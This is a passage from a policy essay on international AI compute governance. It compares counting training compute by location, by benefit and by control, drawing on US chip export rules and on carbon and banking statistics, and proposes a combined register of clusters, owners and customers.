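Partner governments that host data centres disliked their second-tier status under the Diffusion Rule. The new rule names only five countries, which may be worse for those five. A Malaysian university now needs its supplier to get a licence for chips that an American company can receive next door without one. The bureau answers that diversion is more likely in these countries, and the Megaspeed case gives this some support. The bureau also threatens states that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But knowing that a data centre's operator is headquartered in America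 doesn't identify its customers, so the exemption depends on accurate monthly reports. The remote-access test still applies to American operators.

Many members of Congress think American controls are too weak. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, that would extend export controls to remote access. The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal suggests that a statute would be harder to abandon than a rule of this kind. The new rule's origins have also raised doubts. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with one of the bureau's rules.

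In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved physical exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy H200s for use in China while a data centre abroad was refused permission to rent H200s to it. The bureau reviews both kinds of application case by case, so it could decide them consistently, but the rules don't guarantee that it will.

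### Early effects on Chinese developers

Early reports describe a sharp reaction among suppliers. The research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. These reports don't show how much compute Chinese developers have lost. Some of the disruption probably comes from the licence duty for named countries, which also affects data centres with no Chinese customers, and some may reverse once companies get licences.

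SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the rule's way of counting, since a company can spread inference over many unlinked sites more easily than a large training run. It would also move training, the most important work, to places where American officials have the least access. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, and a rule that works through foreign data centres can do little to control them.

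## One training run counted by location, by benefit and by control

The NPT and the American chip rules both combine control with location, which makes it hard to see what either criterion would do alone. To separate them, suppose a firm from country X trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, doing 40% of the work on chips in X and 60% on chips in country Y. When the model goes on sale, 20% of its users are in X, 2% are in Y, and the other 78% are spread evenly across 100 other countries.

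| Rule | X | Y | Each of the 100 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 0 | 10^27 |
| Benefit | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10^27 |
| Control | 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 10^27 |

If these figures were tonnes of carbon dioxide, each would be an accurate share of the harm, and states could choose whichever row they thought fair. For compute, the control row is the most useful for finding large runs because it is the only one with an entry as big as the run itself. Counting by location assigns more compute to Y than to X, although nobody in Y decided what to train. When compute is counted by benefit, the largest entry is a fifth of the run, and each of the 100 other countries has less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

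Counting by control works less well in other cases. If a hundred unrelated firms from Y each use 10^25 FLOP at home to train their own models, Y gets 10^27 FLOP whether we count by location or by control, the same total X received for a single run.

Suppose a customer from country Z rents a cluster in country Y from a cloud company in country X, and uses it for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The run belongs to Y by location. It belongs to X if control means owning the cluster, and to Z if control means using it. If each of the three governments chose the rule that included the run, it would appear in three national accounts and add 3 × 10^27 FLOP to the world total. It would appear in none if each chose a rule that left it out. From here on, "control" alone means control by use.

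### The case for benefit

A country with no large data centres and no AI developers may still use AI in its hospitals, banks and schools. Counting by location or by control would put its share of the training compute close to zero. Counting by benefit would assign it a share, and carbon researchers have already worked out most of the arguments for this approach.

*Consumption-based carbon accounting* (Afionis, Sakai and colleagues, 2016) reports that 20% to 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions come from making products for international trade. A rich country can therefore report lower emissions by importing goods it used to make, a shift that consumption accounts would make visible. The paper cites research in which net transfers of emissions through trade grew by an average of 17% a year and outweighed the cuts developed countries had made at home.

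Country Y is like an exporter. It supplies the land and electricity for 60% of the training but has only 2% of the users. Suppose states agree to spend $100 million a year on inspecting large runs and divide the bill in proportion to compute.

| Rule | X pays | Y pays | Each of the 100 others pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | $40 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Benefit | $20 million | $2 million | $780,000 |
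| Control | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

A full measure of benefit would include the rent, wages and taxes that Y may collect from the data centre, as well as the firm's profits, most of which probably go to X. The number of users is just the easiest part to define, and considering it alone makes charging Y $60 million look harsh.

Whether counting by benefit is fair to countries that only consume AI depends on whether the compute attributed to them brings votes, costs or both. If it brought votes in an international body, counting by benefit would give the 100 countries 78% of the votes, while counting by location or control would give them none. If it brought only a bill, a poor country that uses the model to translate schoolbooks would pay for a training run it had no say in. Assigning costs and votes together would be easier to defend than assigning only one of them.

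Counting by benefit could also cover compute in states that refuse to join an agreement. If X and Y stayed out and the other 100 countries joined, location and control would put none of the run in the members' accounts, while benefit would put 78% of it there. Afionis and colleagues describe a similar argument about the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for developed countries. Counting the emissions from imports would have covered factories in countries without targets. They consider the argument somewhat outdated for carbon, since nearly every country has made a pledge under the Paris Agreement. The argument is stronger for AI because states have no comparable agreement on compute. The members could also bar the firm from selling the model in their countries until it accepted an audit, and with 78% of its users there, the firm would have good reason to accept.

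PPE Society's *Which Emissions Are Mine?* points out that countries and other actors can be related to emissions in different ways, so it isn't obvious which emissions belong to whom. It describes a recent suggestion that counting by consumption would be a significant moral improvement. Applied to AI, the moral argument is that firms train large models because they expect people to pay for them, so the people who pay share the responsibility.

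Responsibility for demand works less well for training than for steel. If a builder cancels an order for girders, the steelworks makes less steel and emits less gas. If everyone in one of the 100 countries stops using the model, the training run is still 10^27 FLOP, and the account moves 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of it to other countries. Nor does one more user add to the compute that went into training. A large fall in demand might persuade the firm to train a smaller model next time, but no single country of this size could cause that. Responsibility for demand fits inference much better, because every request uses some compute.

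The same difficulty limits what a country could do about its entry. According to Afionis and colleagues, a net importer of emissions could make deeper cuts at home, consume less, or help to pay for cuts abroad. A country that only consumes AI has no domestic training to cut, and consuming less would not shrink the run. It could pay for safety work abroad or set conditions for selling the model to its people, but neither would change the FLOP in its account.

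### Measuring use by country

A developer that serves its own model knows how much text the model processes for each account and where the customer pays its bills. From those records it could estimate:

state's entry = training compute × (inference for users in that state ÷ inference for all users)

Counting inference instead of users can change the result substantially. If the 20% of users who live in X account for half of all inference, perhaps because they include companies running many agents, X's entry rises from 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither figure measures how much people benefit, since a hospital may gain more from a short answer than a marketing firm gains from a million words of advertising.

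Business customers would be harder to place. An Irish software company might build an application on the model and sell it in 30 countries, while the developer sees only an account in Ireland. Carbon statisticians follow such chains with tables of trade between industries. They could try the same for AI services, but they would need to know how much inference goes into each industry's exports. According to an account cited by Afionis and colleagues, negotiators in the talks before the Kyoto Protocol considered assigning emissions from international transport by the destination of the cargo or passengers, but dropped the idea as impractical because they had too little data.

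The records would omit two kinds of model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own chips, and the developer has no log of that use. If the developer keeps a model for its own research, there are no outside users to count. Even an ordinary commercial model has no users until training is over, so while the run could still be stopped, a benefit account could only assign it by guessing who would use the model.

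Counting by benefit hides whether compute was concentrated in a single run, and better data would not fix this. If each of the 102 countries trained a model for its own people with exactly the compute that the benefit row assigns to it, X would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Y would use 2 × 10^25 and the others would use 7.8 × 10^24 each. The national totals would be identical to those for the single run of 10^27 FLOP, although the largest model would have used only a fifth as much compute. That ambiguity doesn't matter for dividing a bill, but it makes counting by benefit a poor way to find dangerous runs.

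### The case for location

An account is more useful if someone can act on it. Y's government can send inspectors to the data centre, order the power company to disconnect it, or seize the chips, all without X's permission. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call authority over territory the most enforceable kind, and one that every state has, however small. They see it as especially valuable for states that lack the other main sources of influence: authority over the leading developers, which the United States has, and a market those developers want to sell in, which the EU has.

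To find out which states are hosts, they took a census of six large cloud companies in October 2023. The companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia AI chips. China and the United States had 49 of the 101. The study then sorted countries by the best chips available in them:

| Group | Countries | What territory lets the state do |
|---|---|---|
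| Compute North | 17, including the US and China | Require an audit of the developer's algorithms and data before training starts |
| Compute South | 13 | Decide which systems can run on local chips, with less say over development |
| Compute Desert | All others | Little, unless it builds its own capacity or has influence over hosts |

The same researchers' later census found 24 countries with chips for training, according to ITPro, but the rise from 17 is partly due to its covering nine companies instead of six. The earlier census also left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it counted regions instead of chips. It is therefore good evidence of which states have some power over training, but weak evidence of how much they have. It also shows a drawback of relying on location, since most countries host nothing and would have no part in enforcement.

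Chips are also easier to check than corporate control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a count by location in the most detail. Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster above the size limit in its jurisdiction, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. Private companies could still own the chips.

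The draft's estimates suggest that finding big sites is realistic. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000. To find smaller ones, police and regulators would have to use sales records, reporting laws and interviews with technicians. Watching a known site should be easier than finding one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that existing fences and cameras, if both sides could monitor them, would probably be enough to stop anyone secretly removing chips. It rates this as highly feasible in less than two years.

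The operator of a data centre can be harder to identify than its location. Richardson and colleagues listed a host country for every project but found no operator for more than half of them, perhaps partly because some planned projects did not yet have a named operator. The customer is usually even harder to identify, so a count by control would have larger gaps.

Some checking happens away from the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check how states use large amounts of compute. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Inspectors would generally need the host's cooperation to install or test these. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In the example, most of the people who know what the run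 is for probably work in X, so whistleblower protection in Y would help little. The hardware methods need a lot more research before they could resist a determined cheat. Staff interviews and whistleblower schemes could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Y's control over the run is also limited. Suppose training would take 100 days with both sites working, and Y cuts the power after 50. The firm still has 5 × 10^26 FLOP to do, and its site in X performs 4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That site can finish the run alone in another 125 days, provided it has a copy of the half-trained model. Y would then have delayed the model by 75 days, whereas X could have stopped the run entirely by giving the firm a legally binding order.

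The firm could also avoid most of the delay by renting chips in a third country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on where hardware is. A count by location works best when most potential hosts take part, but for it to work, most of them would have to turn away a paying customer.

### When host and home states disagree

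Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that cloud companies have to obey the laws of both their host countries and their home country. These laws can conflict over data stored abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can demand such data from American companies. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director under oath whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, according to testimony cited in a House of Lords Library briefing.

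The same kind of conflict could arise over a training run, and some versions are easier to resolve than others. If X forbids the run and Y allows it, the firm can satisfy both by stopping, so the stricter rule tends to prevail. The same is true if Y forbids it and X allows it, at least for the part of the run in Y.

The firm has no such way out if one state requires what the other forbids. Y might demand to see the training code before it lets the run begin, while X's export controls prohibit showing that code to foreigners. The firm could cancel the work in Y, but if Y makes the demand after training has finished, the firm has to break one law or the other. The outcome then depends on which government can harm the firm more, and Y may be able to seize billions of dollars' worth of chips.

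Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate with host countries before using American operators to regulate AI abroad, as it did over access to data after the CLOUD Act. An attribution rule could make these negotiations easier by settling in advance which state is responsible for what. For instance, the host might be responsible for the number of chips and the security of the building, and the home state for what its firm trains. The rule wouldn't give either state the power to enter buildings or question engineers in the other's territory.

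Sometimes the state that controls a run is the one others would trust least to report it. If X's government had secretly ordered the firm to train a military model, X would have to report its own violation under a rule based on control. Under a rule based on location, Y would have to report 60% of the work, and it might have no reason to protect X. Splitting the run between countries makes each national total less informative, but it also gives other states a second source of information about the run.

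### Does the rule have to follow the cause of harm?

The case for counting by control assumes that accounts should follow whatever causes the risk. Carbon accounting shows that this doesn't hold in general. Where a tonne is emitted makes almost no difference to warming, yet states count emissions by territory because a government can measure fuel, inspect factories and enforce its laws within its own borders.

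Production accounts have also remained in use despite a serious alternative, consumption accounts. Afionis and colleagues take the fairness argument for consumption accounts seriously but don't expect them to replace production accounts in the foreseeable future, because of uncertainties about technology and policy. They recommend using consumption accounts to understand the effects of trade and to design policies for it. States can thus keep an official account because it works, even while accepting that it is incomplete or unfair.

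Someone who favours counting by control can answer that carbon accountants could choose a rule purely for convenience because every tonne does the same harm. If some countries' tonnes did ten times as much damage as others', territorial totals would be misleading, and states might well have chosen a different rule. Compute is more like that hypothetical case, because units of compute differ in how much harm they do. This is a good answer, and it means the carbon precedent shows only that a rule can ignore the cause of harm when every unit is equally harmful.

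Even so, the answer supports recording control more than assigning national totals by control, because those totals don't distinguish Y's hundred small firms from X's one large run. A record can show that one firm directed a single run of 10^27 FLOP, regardless of whether the run counts towards X, Y or the users' countries.

Territory doesn't always have the practical advantage, either. X's courts can reach the firm's managers, bank accounts and engineers, which may matter more than the chips. Belfield asks how a government could ensure the safety of advanced models trained on its territory or by companies headquartered there, and suggests duties that cover both. American companies would tell their government about large data centres in the United States and about large foreign jobs on data centres they own. Control may be nearly as enforceable as location for a state as powerful as the United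 States, but not for most states, because they have no large developers to give orders to.

Whether "risk depends on control" implies "count by control" depends on the purpose of the count. The conclusion follows if the purpose is to identify whose decisions could produce a dangerous model, but not if it is to send inspectors to the right building or to divide a bill.

### Which rule suits which purpose

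| Purpose | Location | Benefit | Control by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a dangerous concentration | Weak if a run uses several countries | Very weak | Good for each actor, weak for national totals |
| Enforcement | Strong at the site | Weak, except by closing a market | Strong if the home state is willing and able |
| Fairness | Hosts pay for work that mostly serves others | Users share the cost, even if they had no say | The developer's state pays for everyone |
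| Resistance to gaming | Companies can move or split the work | A run spreads over many accounts without any cheating | Companies can hide behind subsidiaries |
| Avoiding double counting | Easy, since a chip is in one place | Possible if the shares add up to 100% | Possible if all states use one definition |

A limit on national totals shows how the three ways of counting differ in how they can be gamed. Suppose a treaty allows no state more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year, and the firm's run is the only one. Counted by location, Y exceeds the limit with 6 × 10^26. The firm can fix this by moving a tenth of the work to X, which leaves both states at exactly 5 × 10^26 without making the model less capable. Counted by benefit, every state is already within the limit. Counted by control, X has twice its allowance, and moving the chips would not change that. The firm would have to train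 a smaller model or disguise who controls the run, perhaps by having a subsidiary in another country sign for half of the compute.

Control is thus the hardest of the three rules to satisfy without making the run smaller, though a firm could probably fake compliance with it more easily than with the other two by using false paperwork. How serious that is depends on the firm. A large listed company would struggle to hide a subsidiary from its auditors and staff, while a private company with a cooperative government might manage it for years.

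No national limit works well here, whichever counting rule it uses. A limit on each training run would cover the firm's 10^27 FLOP run wherever the chips were, but not the runs of Y's hundred small firms. The draft treaty on superintelligence takes this approach and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspection would still depend on location, because American and Chinese inspectors would be physically present at the site.

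### A record of both

Banking statisticians have dealt with a similar choice by keeping two sets of figures. Most international statistics go by residence, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. It also groups balance sheets by the country of a company's headquarters, which it calls the nationality view. A loan from a French bank's branch in Hong Kong belongs to Hong Kong by residence and to France by nationality. Its *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* describes a set of banking data that statisticians can sort either way. When companies work through offshore affiliates, residence figures hide some links between countries, which the organisation finds by reassigning the affiliates to their parents.

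A compute record could do the same if it listed chips by location and showed who controls each site. Here is how it might show all three invented cases, assuming the firm from X owns the chips it uses and Y's small firms rent theirs from a local company. A full version would add the number and type of chips.

| Site | Host | Work done (FLOP) | Owner from | Customer from | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
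| 1 | X | 4 × 10^26 | X | X | Part of run A |
| 2 | Y | 6 × 10^26 | X | X | Part of run A |
| 3 | Y | 10^27 | X | Z | Run B |
| 4 | Y | 10^27 | Y | Y | 100 runs of 10^25 |

Anyone with this record can work out several national totals from the same data:

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total by location | 4 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 0 |
| Total by owner | 2 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 0 |
| Total by customer | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
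| Largest run by one customer | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The first three rows each add up to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so nothing is missing or counted twice. Y looks far more important than X or Z when compute is counted by location, but all three look the same when it is counted by customer. The last row matters most for a dangerous model, and it depends on the column that links sites to runs. Without that column, nobody could tell that sites 1 and 2 were used for the same model.

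Parts of such a record already exist. The dataset from Richardson and colleagues covers hosts and operators, but not customers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Their maps leave out the nationality of cloud companies, which they recommend that future work consider along with location. For customers, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a plan in which developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check that notice before providing the compute. The notices would record who is training such a model and where.

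When two states are involved, they can check each other's figures. Suppose Y reports that the firm used 6 × 10^26 FLOP at site 2, but the firm tells X that it used only 4 × 10^26 abroad. The gap of 2 × 10^26 is enough to train another model above the American threshold, so both governments have a reason to investigate. The check fails if the two governments are cheating together, or if the firm gives both the same false figure. It also can't detect a site that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones.

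The controller's name would be the least reliable entry, because it can change in weeks and subletting can hide it. Banking statistics have the same problem, as BIS notes that statisticians usually lose track of the lender once a loan is sold in a secondary market. An error in the controller's name would leave the count of chips intact. But if states kept only a count by control, the same error would assign the whole cluster to the wrong country or omit it.

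A double record also leaves governments to decide which column a treaty's limits or fees would apply to, and each would argue for the one that gave it the lowest figure. They could use different columns for different duties, though. The host could be responsible for declaring chips and admitting inspectors, and the customer's home state for making sure that its firm had permission for the run.

Governments and companies are most likely to object on grounds of secrecy, because a list of every large cluster, its owner and its customer would be valuable to spies, saboteurs and competitors. Cloud companies already treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give figures. But states have shared sensitive lists before without publishing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature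 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how, under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites in a classified agreement. Governments could similarly show the list of clusters only to inspectors and publish national totals for compute.
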